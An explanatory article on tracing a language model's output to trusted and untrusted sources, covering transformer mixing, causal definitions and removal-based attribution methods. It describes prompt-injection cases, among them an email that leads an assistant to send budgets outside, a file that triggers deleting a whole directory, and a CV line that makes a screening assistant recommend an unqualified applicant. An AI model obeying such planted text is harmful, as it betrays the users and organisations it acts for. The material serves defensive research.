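# Attributing a language model's output to trusted and untrusted sources

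## How a language model combines its inputs

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. Each prediction depends on the text that comes before it and on what the model learned in training. Attribution is the attempt to determine which of these sources a piece of output depends on, and how strongly. This matters in practice because assistants now combine instructions from the company that runs them, requests from users, entries from internal databases, and web pages that anyone could have written.

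In an invented example, an events company runs an assistant that answers questions about venues. The company has instructed it to give seated capacity and to use the most recent figure available. A user asks how many people the Halden Arena holds. The assistant looks up the company's own venue file, where an entry from 2023 lists 8,400 seats. It also fetches a fan site page that nobody at the company has checked, which lists 9,100 seats after a refurbishment in 2025. The assistant answers "9,100".

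The figure 9,100 appears only on the fan site's page. But the model chose it over the older entry because the company's instruction favours recent figures, and it gave an answer about this arena only because the user asked. The date in the venue file probably mattered too, since the model had to compare dates to find the most recent figure. The arena may also have appeared in the model's training text. Whether 9,100 counts as a trusted figure depends on what we mean when we say it "comes from" a source.

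### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines these as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word. A number like 9,100 may take up several tokens, depending on the model. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces a token. In a typical assistant, it is one long sequence made up of the instruction, then the question, the venue entry and the web page.

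For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_w is the logit of token w, its probability is

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the arena answer could begin with "9", "8" or "About", with logits of 3, 2 and 0, and ignore every other token. Then "9" has a probability of about 71% and "8" about 26%. Now take the web page away, and suppose that the logit of "9" drops to 0 while the other two stay put. The probability of "8" jumps to about 79%, although its own logit has not moved. A source can therefore make a token less likely just by raising a rival.

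The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. So the first digit of the answer is part of the input when the model computes the second.

### How the layers mix the sources

Most current language models use an architecture called a transformer to turn tokens into logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer in terms of its residual stream, a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which represents that token. Each layer then adds another vector to it, and after the last layer a single linear map turns the vector at the final position into logits.

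Each layer makes two kinds of addition to the vector at each position, one of which comes from the attention heads. A head compares the current vector with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. The position from which the model will produce its answer can therefore pick up "9,100" from the web page, "most recent" from the instruction and "2023" from the venue entry. A head cannot use later positions, so influence runs only forwards through the text.

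The other addition comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues report an interpretation of this network as a kind of memory. On this view, part of the network detects patterns in the current vector, and each detected pattern adds an associated vector that was stored in the weights during training. This is one way for in-weight knowledge to enter an answer. For example, the name of the arena may bring in a seating figure that appears nowhere in the context. Training also sets the matrices that the attention heads use, so the weights affect even an answer that copies every digit from a document.

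Each layer mixes information that earlier layers have already mixed. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives an example with two attention steps. In the first step, position A takes in information from position B, and position C takes in information from position D. In the second step, A attends to C. The vector at A is then a sum of eight terms, a token term and a position term for each of the four tokens, so it includes information from D's token even though A never attended to D.

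Something similar can happen in the arena case. The company's instruction comes before the web page, so by the middle layers the vectors at the web page's positions may already contain traces of the instruction. A later head that fetches information from those positions may therefore also fetch some of the instruction.

In the worked case, each of the eight terms occupies its own set of directions in the vector, so a third head could still separate them. Feed-forward networks can remove this separation because they apply a non-linear function to the whole mixture, and the result need not split into one part per source. For instance, a unit might respond only when "capacity" and "2025" are both present, and its contribution then belongs to neither word alone. Ferrando and colleagues write the final logits as a sum, but its terms correspond to attention heads and feed-forward blocks, not documents.

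### Why no tag of origin survives

None of these steps uses a variable that records who wrote a token. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) point out in *Origin Is All You Need* that the attention score between two positions depends only on the two vectors, with no term for provenance. The model also receives position information, but this gives the order of the text, not who wrote it. The application that assembled the context may have an exact record of which tokens came from the fan site, but a standard model does not receive it.

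A language model receives markers that separate the system's messages from the user's and from the results of tools. These markers are also tokens, and they work only as far as the model has learned to act on them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of gpt-oss-20b and several other models. They found that the models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on a text's style than on its marker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a database engine is built to treat instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. In his view, methods that highlight which part is data add a distinction on top of a technology that doesn't have it.

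Zhang and colleagues tried to build the distinction into the model, and their attempt shows why this is hard. In their design, the application gives each token one of four origin labels, and the model adds a learned vector for that label to the token's embedding. This is not enough on its own, because the embeddings grow during further training and normalisation (a rescaling of the vector that transformers apply before their layers) then dilutes the added signal. So they also add a learnable multiplier for the signal and a term for origin in the attention scores.

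Even then, they require only that the output not follow instructions in the untrusted text, which may still influence the output in other ways. Their labels also describe only inputs. Once the assistant has written "9,100", the figure goes back into the context labeled as the assistant's own text, whatever sources the model used to produce it.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) states that any input token may influence any output token. The architecture leaves a path open from every earlier token to every later one, but the influence along most of those paths could be tiny in a given case.

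### Internal is not the same as trusted

People often confuse the distinction between internal and external sources with the distinction between the weights and the context. External sources are texts that someone else put into the context, such as the user's question or the fan site's page. "Internal" can mean either the weights or text that the model wrote earlier, such as notes, reasoning or a previous answer. This earlier text is also in the context, so an investigator can read it and delete it to see what changes, which is harder to do with a single fact in the weights.

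The other distinction is between trusted and untrusted sources. People or systems assign these labels according to who could have written a source, and the labels cut across the first distinction:

| | Labelled trusted | Labelled untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| External text | The company's venue file | The fan site's page |
| The model's own earlier text | A note the assistant wrote when it had read only the instruction and the venue file | The assistant's summary of the fan site's page |
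| Knowledge in the weights | Ordinary arithmetic, which the company lets the assistant do unchecked | A seating figure recalled from training, which the company wants a document to confirm |

Neither distinction settles what is true. Suppose the arena really did add 700 seats in 2025 and nobody updated the venue file. Then the untrusted page is right and the trusted record is wrong. Or suppose that the model learned a figure of 7,900 from text that predates some earlier extension. That figure is internal, no attacker slipped it into the context, and it is still wrong. (Nor does "internal" mean that no outsider wrote it, since developers gather much of their training text from the open web.)

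### Who assigns trust

In practice, the application assigns the first labels, based on the channel through which each text arrived. According to the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the application, not the model, sets each message's role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). The role determines how much authority the instructions in the message have. Tool outputs, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default, though a higher-ranking instruction can delegate some to them.

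Authority in this sense is permission to give instructions, which is only one kind of trust. The venue file in the example would reach the model as a tool output. By OpenAI's default, the file would have no authority to instruct the assistant, but the company would still rely on it for seat counts. A message's role also doesn't always show where it came from, because developers may submit "assistant" messages that no assistant generated.

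Other designs classify sources differently. Zhang and colleagues include the assistant's own earlier tokens among the permitted sources and treat only external content as untrusted. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) leaves the decision to the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. The system loads a configuration of security labels when the principal logs in, and it treats any source that the principal does not know or does not trust as untrusted. It treats the model itself as trusted as long as the model reads only trusted information. That is a reasonable assumption about hijacking, but a model that has not been hijacked can still recall the arena's capacity incorrectly.

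Sometimes the model has to judge for itself how much to trust a source. OpenAI asks it to consider how much control the user probably has over a file. An instruction file in the user's current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. The model makes this judgement through the same computation described above, so untrusted text can influence it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries (2026)* concludes that a system that needs guarantees has to keep the record of provenance outside the model, in a form that untrusted text cannot forge.

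Keeping that record is straightforward for whole documents but harder once a system combines them. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an assistant appends a file of medical studies from an external database to a clinic's own file of patient observations. The merged file is stored on the clinic's system, but someone outside the clinic wrote part of it.

### What people want attribution for

The most common use of attribution is checking an answer. Someone planning a show for 9,000 people would want to know whether the answer "9,100" came from the venue file or a fan site, and would have reason to phone the arena if it came from the fan site. A wrong attribution is worse than none here, because citing the venue file for the fan site's figure would falsely reassure the planner.

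Investigators want attribution after something has gone wrong. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to read the emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. One email, from an attacker, contains an instruction to send all the budgets to an outside address, and the assistant does so. Every email in the batch was in the context, and the investigator needs to find the one that explains the extra message. The assistant may have read the responsible text much earlier in the task. In a further variant, an external file contains an instruction that applies only if the assistant is about to delete something. The assistant reads the file and forwards it to a colleague without incident. When it goes to delete that one file, as the user had asked, it deletes everything in the directory.

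Attribution is most demanding when a system has to decide, before any harm occurs, whether it may act on an output. Štorek and colleagues describe an assistant that screens job applicants. The trusted instruction asks for at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. The applicant's CV lists two years of JavaScript and some Python, but it also contains a line telling the assistant to recommend the candidate anyway, at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant does so.

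Checking only whether untrusted text influenced the recommendation would not help, because a useful recommendation has to depend on the CV. The CV should count as evidence about the applicant without determining the criteria for the decision. Štorek and colleagues similarly criticize security systems that mark everything an untrusted input could have reached as untrusted. In a language model, that includes nearly everything downstream, so the marking blocks useful information along with attacks. Acting on an output with any confidence requires measuring how much each source contributed to each part of it.

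## What it means for a token to come from a source

Someone who asks where the answer "9,100" came from may want to know whether the assistant would have given a different figure without the fan site's page, or whether any document supports the figure. These questions can have different answers for the same token, so an attribution score is hard to interpret until we know which question it is meant to answer.

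### Necessary and sufficient sources

A source is necessary for an output if the output would not occur without it. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that the law calls the same idea the "but-for" test: but for A, B would not have occurred. In the arena example, the fan page is necessary because without it the assistant would report the 8,400 seats in the venue file.

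A language model only assigns probabilities, so removing a source rarely makes a token impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect's chance would have been much lower without the cause. With the invented logits from the arena example, removing the page lowers the probability of "9" from 71% to about 11%. The software could still pick "9" without the page, but the token depends on the page in Lewis's sense. "Much lower" has no fixed threshold, so a yes-or-no answer requires choosing a threshold.

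A source is sufficient if it yields the output without the other context sources. Hardly any document meets this definition literally, because without the user's question the assistant would have no reason to mention seats. Investigators therefore usually keep the question and remove the other documents. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) defines necessity and sufficiency by whether the model answers correctly. A segment of the context is necessary if the model gets the answer wrong without it, and sufficient if a small set containing it is enough to recover the answer. These definitions work for benchmarks with known answers but are less useful for explaining mistakes. If the fan site's figure were false, removing the page would make the answer correct, so the page would not count as necessary even though the wrong answer depended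 on it.

### Actual causes

Suppose the venue file also listed 9,100 seats. Deleting either document would then leave the answer unchanged, so by the but-for test neither document contributed. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, offer a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations that determine each variable's value from the others. An event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

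1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of other variables under which changing X would remove the outcome. With X unchanged, the outcome must survive that setting, or any part of it, even if we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In one of their examples, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. The first match is a cause because the fire would depend on it if the second arsonist had dropped nothing, and the second match is a cause for the same reason. The third condition excludes irrelevant details, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as a cause. Similarly, when both documents list 9,100, each is a cause of the answer.

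The long second condition handles cases in which one potential cause takes effect before another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Most people would call only Suzy's throw the cause, but a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke treats the two throws alike. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle's breaking would seem to depend on Billy's throw. But if we restore the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole even though he threw, so his throw fails the second condition.

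The same ambiguity can arise with documents. Suppose the model copied 9,100 from the venue file and would have used the fan page only as a fallback. Removing either document or both could give the same results as if the model had drawn on both. Halpern and Pearl conclude that telling such cases apart requires a variable that differs between them. In a transformer, that variable would probably have to be internal, such as the information an attention head fetched.

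Halpern later proposed a stricter test, which lets an investigator hold other variables at their actual values but not imagine different ones. Under this test, when two documents are duplicates, the pair is the cause and each document is only "part of a cause". This usefully separates duplicates from documents that are both needed, each of which is a full cause. But the verdict changes if we add variables for the mechanism. In Halpern's version of the forest fire, lightning and a match are each enough to start the fire. If the causal model includes whether the fire started through lightning alone, the match alone or both together, each becomes a full cause again. Halpern's defense is that someone who includes those variables cares how the fire started.

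The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a simpler test for actual causes, called "NESS", under which a cause is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, shows that a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition on all the examples that Halpern and Pearl consider. He also argues that equations alone are not enough to identify causes, and adds a theory of what normally happens. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival if we may imagine poison in the cup, but most people would say it isn't one. A company's instruction to ignore commands in web pages raises the same problem when the page contains no commands.

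Actual causation is also not always transitive, so A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a doctor treats a patient on Monday, so a colleague does not treat him on Tuesday. Two doses would kill him, so the missed second dose is a cause of his being alive. But Monday's treatment is not a cause, because without it he would have received his one dose on Tuesday and lived. Similarly, a page may not affect an answer even if it affects a summary that affects the answer.

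### Support without use

A document can support a statement that it did not help produce. Suppose a local newspaper that the assistant never read also reported 9,100 seats. Someone planning a show could cite the newspaper, but it would not explain why the assistant wrote 9,100. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that influenced it.

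Corroborative attribution compares a statement with a source. Worledge and colleagues list three common tests: the source contains the exact words, the source contains a paraphrase with the same meaning, or the statement follows logically from the source (textual entailment). None of these tests involves the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer if a different model had written it.

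Contributive attribution concerns how much a source affected the model's output. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data by comparing the model with one trained without the source. In their example, the original model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without some source answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the new answer no longer implies the precise figure. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute in this sense, although the wording changed. They also describe a version that compares how well each model predicts the original answer, regardless of whether the meaning changes. For text in the context, the comparison takes much less compute, because an investigator can rerun the same model without the document.

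A token can be attributed to a source in one of these senses but not the other. The company's instruction to use the most recent figure contributed to "9,100" but is no evidence for it. The unread newspaper is evidence for the figure, even though it contributed nothing to the output. Corroboration doesn't establish that the figure is true, since the fan page corroborates 9,100 even if its owner made the number up.

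Trinh and colleagues further divide contribution into two levels. A segment contributes at the text level if its text contributes to the response, and at the knowledge level if the knowledge in it does. The two coincide when the model could get the information only from that segment, and differ when the weights also hold it. In one of their examples, a passage of documentation explains that a function called df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library for handling data. The model may already know this, so removing the passage might change nothing. A score near zero could therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it.

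Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank the passage the same whether or not the weights also hold the fact. This is debatable, because if the model answered from its weights, a text-level score near zero is accurate, and a high score would describe what the passage could have contributed. Someone checking the answer against the documentation would still want to see the passage, but someone who suspects that a web page has steered the model would want the text-level score.

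### Content and selection

A source can determine an output without supplying any of its words. Content is the material in the output, and selection is the influence that determined which material appears. In the original arena example, the fan page supplied the content, while the company's instruction and the two dates helped select it.

Computer security similarly distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program copies or transforms data into its output, from implicit flows, in which the data determines which branch of the program runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe an injected instruction that emails an outsider the word "rich!" if a customer's balance exceeds a threshold. The email reveals that the balance is high without containing any of its digits. In a variant, the program skips a branch that would have changed a variable,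 and the variable's unchanged value reveals information about the balance. CaMeL, a system for protecting AI agents, misses this leak because it marks variables only on the branch that the program takes. A web page could affect an assistant's answer in the same way, by causing the assistant to leave out a warning.

A language model copies figures and chooses between them in the same attention and feed-forward steps, so an investigator can't find a branch in the code that makes the choice, as they could in an ordinary program. But they can often separate content from selection by editing the sources. If changing 9,100 to 9,200 in a document changes the answer to 9,200, that document supplies content. If an edit leaves every available figure in place but the model switches from one figure to another, the edited text affects selection.

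*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as "reaching" the output if the output visibly copies or transforms its content, or if the content determines something like a decision, a selection or a computed value. An input that the model reads but doesn't use in the output, such as a delimiter in one of the paper's examples, doesn't count. Across calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source repositories, the paper found that 12–14% of the inputs that programs inserted into prompts did not reach the output. The definition doesn't determine which source the model used when several contain the same content. If two documents list 9,100 and the output includes that number, it visibly reflects both, even if the model copied from only one.

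### Four hard cases

In each of these variants of the arena example, the assistant answers "9,100". Every variant keeps the company's instruction and the user's question, and the model learned about the arena in training only in case (d).

- (a) The venue file and the fan page both list 9,100 seats.
- (b) The venue file lists 8,400 seats before the refurbishment, and the fan page reports that the refurbishment added 700. Neither document gives the total.
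- (c) The venue file lists 8,400 seats with the upper tier closed and 9,100 with it open. The fan page reports that the tier is now open. Without the page, the assistant would answer 8,400.
- (d) The fan page lists 9,100 seats, and the model learned the same figure in training. The venue file has no entry for the arena.

| | Necessary | Sufficient | Actual cause | Actual cause, stricter test | Supports "9,100" |
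|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Same figure in both | Neither | Each | Each | Only the pair | Each |
| (b) Half in each | Both | Neither | Each | Each | Only the two together |
| (c) File supplies, page selects | Both | Neither | Each | Each | File by exact match; only the two together by entailment |
| (d) Page repeats the weights | Not the page | The page | The page, if in-weight knowledge is a variable | The page is part of a cause, on the same condition | The page |

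When both documents list the same figure, a test for necessity alone would suggest that the answer depends on neither. Xu and colleagues point out that removing one input at a time fails on duplicated content for this reason. Sufficiency is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the answer. The model would have produced 9,100 from the trusted file alone, so an untrusted page with the same number is less worrying.

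Corroboration also works poorly when each document holds half the needed information. The tests that Worledge and colleagues describe score one source at a time, and neither the file nor the page alone implies 9,100. They allow a sentence to be split into clauses that different sources support, but this doesn't help with a single number calculated from two documents.

A causal test gives the same results when the page selects between the file's two figures as when each document supplies half of the answer. Separating content from selection distinguishes the two cases. In the first, the file supplies all the content, and the page determines which part appears. A citation based on exact matching would point only to the trusted file, so a reader would not learn that an untrusted page determined which figure was used. If the page instead contained a command to quote the largest figure available,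 the causal results would be the same, but the two documents would no longer jointly support the answer. A causal test therefore cannot distinguish an assistant that weighed evidence from one that obeyed a command.

When the figure is already stored in the model's weights, sufficiency is too easy to satisfy. Even a blank page would pass, because the model would output 9,100 with no documents at all. Trinh and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the model's accuracy without any context. Whether the page is an actual cause depends on how the investigator sets up the variables. Halpern and Pearl treat some conditions as fixed background, such as the oxygen in a forest fire, and background conditions cannot be causes. If the weights are background, we can't consider a case where they lack the figure, so the page is not a cause. If the figure's presence in the weights is a variable, the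 page is a cause, but testing this is difficult because it means removing one fact from the weights.

### Compared with what?

The verdicts in the table compare "9,100" with any other answer, and a narrower comparison can give a different result. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that would have burned in May if heavy rain hadn't fallen in April, and that burned in June instead. The rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but it did not cause the fire. Likewise, in the original arena example, the fan page is a cause of the assistant's giving 9,100 rather than 8,400, but not of its giving a figure at all, since it would have given 8,400 without the page.

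Logits make such contrasts easy to calculate. For any two tokens w and v,

log(p(w) / p(v)) = z_w − z_v

With the invented logits, removing the page changes the difference between "9" and "8" from 1 to −2, while the difference between "8" and "About" stays at 2. So the page helps to explain why the model preferred "9" to "8", but not why it preferred "8" to "About", even though removing the page makes "8" more likely.

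Attribution also depends on how much of the output we ask about. If the venue file listed 9,000 seats, the page listed 9,100, and the model wrote 9,100, either document could account for the 9, but only the page could account for the 1.

The result also depends on what replaces the source. An investigator could delete the fan page or change its date to 2021. If changing the date made the answer fall back to 8,400, the date mattered. Replacing the page with one from another fan site that lists 9,100 might not change the answer. Halpern and Pearl note that "X rather than Y caused the outcome" can mean either that Y would have prevented the outcome or that Y would have caused it too but didn't happen. The other fan site fits the second reading.

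### Is the question meaningful at all?

One could object that asking which source a token comes from makes no sense for a transformer, because its layers mix the sources together. It would be like asking whether a rectangle's area comes from its length or its width.

The comparison is fair, but we can still say how the area depends on the width. A rectangle 4 metres long and 2 metres wide would have an area of 12 square metres instead of 8 if it were a metre wider, even though there is no fact about how many of the square metres come from the width. Similarly, an investigator can claim that the model would prefer 8,400 to 9,100 if a blank page replaced the fan page. However thoroughly the layers mix their inputs, the investigator can test this claim by running the model again with the blank page.

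Whether a token came from a source depends on the chosen variables and contrast. Halpern and Pearl accept this for all causal claims, and acknowledge that two closely related models of the same situation can lead to different conclusions about causation. They see this as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model better represents what we care about.

In some respects a language model fits their framework better than a forest fire does. The equations are the network's computation, which anyone with the weights can run. Influence runs only forwards, so there is no feedback, which their main definition excludes. An investigator can also treat the random choice of tokens as part of the fixed background. But the investigator still has to decide whether the variables should be documents, sentences or internal vectors.

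The objection is stronger against percentages. A claim that 70% of an answer came from trusted sources needs a rule for dividing joint effects, and more than one rule is reasonable. If the venue file supplies 8,400 seats and the fan page supplies the other 700, the file accounts for about 92% of the seats. But the assistant would not have answered "9,100" without both documents, so an equal split is also defensible.

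## Measuring dependence by removing a source

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on a document is to delete the document and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Several attribution methods for language models work this way. They differ mainly in which deletions they try and how they turn the results into scores.

### The leave-one-out effect

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out effect of a source s as

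effect(s) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

where R is the model's response, Q is the question, and C is the rest of the context, divided into sources such as sentences, paragraphs or documents. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose that "9,100" consists of the tokens "9", "," and "100", and that the comma is certain to follow the "9". The table extends the invented probabilities from the arena example:

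| Removed | p("9") | p("100") after "9," | p(response) | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.67 | |
| Fan page | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.0044 | 5.03 |
| Instruction to prefer recent figures | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Venue file | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | −0.24 |

The logarithms are natural, so an effect of 5.03 means the answer is about 150 times as likely with the fan page as without it. The venue file has a negative effect because it gives a different figure, which makes 9,100 less likely. The model may still have used the file, by comparing its date with the fan page's.

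The relative sizes of the scores depend on the scale. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. On that scale, the fan page scores 0.67 and the instruction 0.25, a ratio of less than three. The ratio is eleven on the logarithmic scale, but neither ratio shows what share of the answer came from each source.

After each deletion, the investigator keeps the original response and has the model recalculate only the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The 0.04 in the table is therefore the probability of "100" when the response already contains a "9," that the model probably wouldn't have written without the page. More than half of the page's score comes from this one token.

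Since the method holds the response fixed, the score also doesn't show what the model would have written without the source. The fan page would score 5.03 whether the model would otherwise have answered "8,400" or responded that it had no figure. The difference would matter to someone planning a show, but finding it requires generating a new answer without the page.

One advantage of rescoring is that the model can score a whole response in one pass, whereas writing a new one takes a pass for each token. Another is that the investigator doesn't have to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. For models whose providers don't reveal probabilities, Wang and colleagues instead generate a new output and compare it with the original using BLEU, a measure of overlapping words. But such a measure can miss an important difference, since "The arena seats 8,400" overlaps heavily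 with "The arena seats 9,100".

Liu and colleagues never remove the question, and they score only the sources in C. If an investigator puts the company's instruction in the fixed part with the question, the instruction gets no score, however much it shaped the answer.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

For a context of 200 passages, exact leave-one-out takes 201 calls to the model, one with every passage present and 200 that each leave out a different passage. AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts that reduce this computation.

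One shortcut is to reuse earlier computation. The vectors at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so deleting passage 150 leaves the results for the first 149 passages valid. In theory this halves the arithmetic, though Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.

Another shortcut tests groups of passages before single passages. Suppose the 200 passages form 20 groups of ten. The investigator first removes each group in turn, which takes 21 calls, and keeps only the four groups with the largest effects. Removing each of the 40 remaining passages in turn from this shortened context takes another 41 calls. By the paper's formula, this cuts the computation to about a seventh. The shortcut works if the effect of removing a group is close to the sum of its members' effects. The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on HotpotQA,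 a set of questions that require information from several documents. The correlation between a paragraph's effect and the sum of its sentences' effects was 0.97. The approximation would be worse if a paragraph made the same point twice, because removing either sentence alone might change little.

A smaller model can also be used in place of the large one, since it only has to assign probabilities to the response that the large model wrote. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. But a small model may not know facts that the large one does, so it may depend more on the documents.

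Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by how well the fast scores identified the few sources with unusually large effects under exact leave-one-out. AttriBoT balanced speed and accuracy better than the other methods they tried. These results show that the shortcuts approximate leave-one-out well, but not that leave-one-out finds the right sources.

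### Fitting a model to random deletions

Leave-one-out removes one source at a time from an otherwise complete context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove many sources at once, in random combinations:

1. Keep or delete each source with probability 1/2, and repeat this to get, say, 32 different contexts.
2. For each context, calculate the probability p of the original response and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
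3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it was absent, and the weight w_i is the source's score. If two sources have weights of 3 and 2, the linear model predicts that deleting both will lower the log-odds by 5. The model predicts log-odds instead of a probability because a sum of weights can fall below 0 or above 1.

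Ordinary regression would need at least as many contexts as sources. ContextCite needs fewer because it uses LASSO, a kind of regression that sets most small weights to zero, which suits cases where only a handful of sources matter. If k of d sources matter, the required number of contexts grows roughly as k log d. In one example, 32 contexts were enough for a text of 98 sentences, and the effects of the two most important sentences roughly added up. The same 32 calls can be reused for every statement in the response, so an investigator can score each one separately with little extra computation.

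Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. With 32 contexts, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out and scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did much worse with Phi-3-mini.

The researchers also planted malicious instructions in documents. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets contained only about 20 examples each. In one miss, the planted text was an instruction to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. The model added the false detail to an otherwise ordinary answer, and the planted sentence did not get the top score. An attack that changes one detail affects the probability of the whole response less than one that replaces the response. Scoring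 only the suspicious phrase should help in such cases.

In another case, the planted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarize an article. ContextCite instead gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted text, so this apparent miss was probably a correct attribution.

The linear model fails when effects don't add up, for example when many sources contain the same information and the response changes only if all of them are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few random contexts out of the fit and checking whether the model predicts their results. They also found that predictions were less accurate when the sources were single words, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

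### Searching a long context

Investigators often want only the few passages that matter most, and TracLLM searches for these directly. To find the top five of 200 passages, it divides them into eight groups of 25, scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores, and splits each of those in half. It then scores the ten new groups and repeats until each group contains a single passage. This takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores.

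The method can use any removal-based score for the groups, including leave-one-out. Wang and colleagues also use Shapley values, which average a group's effect over different orders of adding the groups. The search then takes about 58 calls for each order, compared with 200 for scoring the passages directly. The difference grows with the length of the context, because doubling the number of passages adds only one round. But the search can discard an important passage early if another passage in its group has the opposite effect on the answer.

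To test TracLLM, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in long documents. They checked which passages each method identified as the cause of the wrong answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, 94–98% of the passages TracLLM returned were malicious, depending on the dataset. ContextCite reached 72–90% with 500 random contexts, and leave-one-out reached only 17–21%. Leave-one-out did poorly because deleting one copy of the instruction leaves the other four in place.

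A much simpler method did about as well as TracLLM. It calculates the probability of the response with each passage alone as the context, so it tests sufficiency. It also reached 94–98% and took about five seconds per answer, while TracLLM took six to eleven minutes. In a second experiment, the researchers planted false statements in the database from which the model retrieved its documents, and TracLLM was ahead by only two or three percentage points.

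The simple method suits these experiments because each planted passage could usually produce the wrong answer by itself. Wang and colleagues point out that the method works poorly when an answer requires reasoning over two passages. In their example, one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, another states that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither passage alone makes that answer likely. An investigator could reasonably try the simple method first and use a slower one if no single passage explains the answer.

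### How many calls are enough?

The methods so far depend on patterns that researchers have observed in particular models and datasets. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove how many calls to the model are enough to approximate every leave-one-out effect if the model meets a condition called stability.

One method gives each token a setting from 0, which leaves the token fully active, to 1, which suppresses it completely. Some measurement of the output, such as the log-probability of the response, is then a function φ(w), where w is the list of all the settings. The method expands this function as a Taylor series around the full prompt, where every setting is 0. The first-order terms describe the effect of suppressing each token slightly. Higher-order terms describe how that effect changes as suppression increases, and how tokens affect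 the output jointly.

Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the collection of all coefficients of order r, and let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The function is stable if, for every positive number B and every order r from 1 upwards,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. This has two useful consequences. The higher-order terms shrink so quickly that the algorithm can ignore all but the first few. And because the limit on the total stays the same however long the prompt is, only a limited number of tokens can have large effects.

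The algorithm calculates the first-order terms for all tokens exactly, using the gradient (the rates at which the output changes as each token dims). It estimates the next few orders by dimming the tokens in random combinations. It suppresses the tokens whose estimates are likely to be worst, one at a time, and measures each effect directly.

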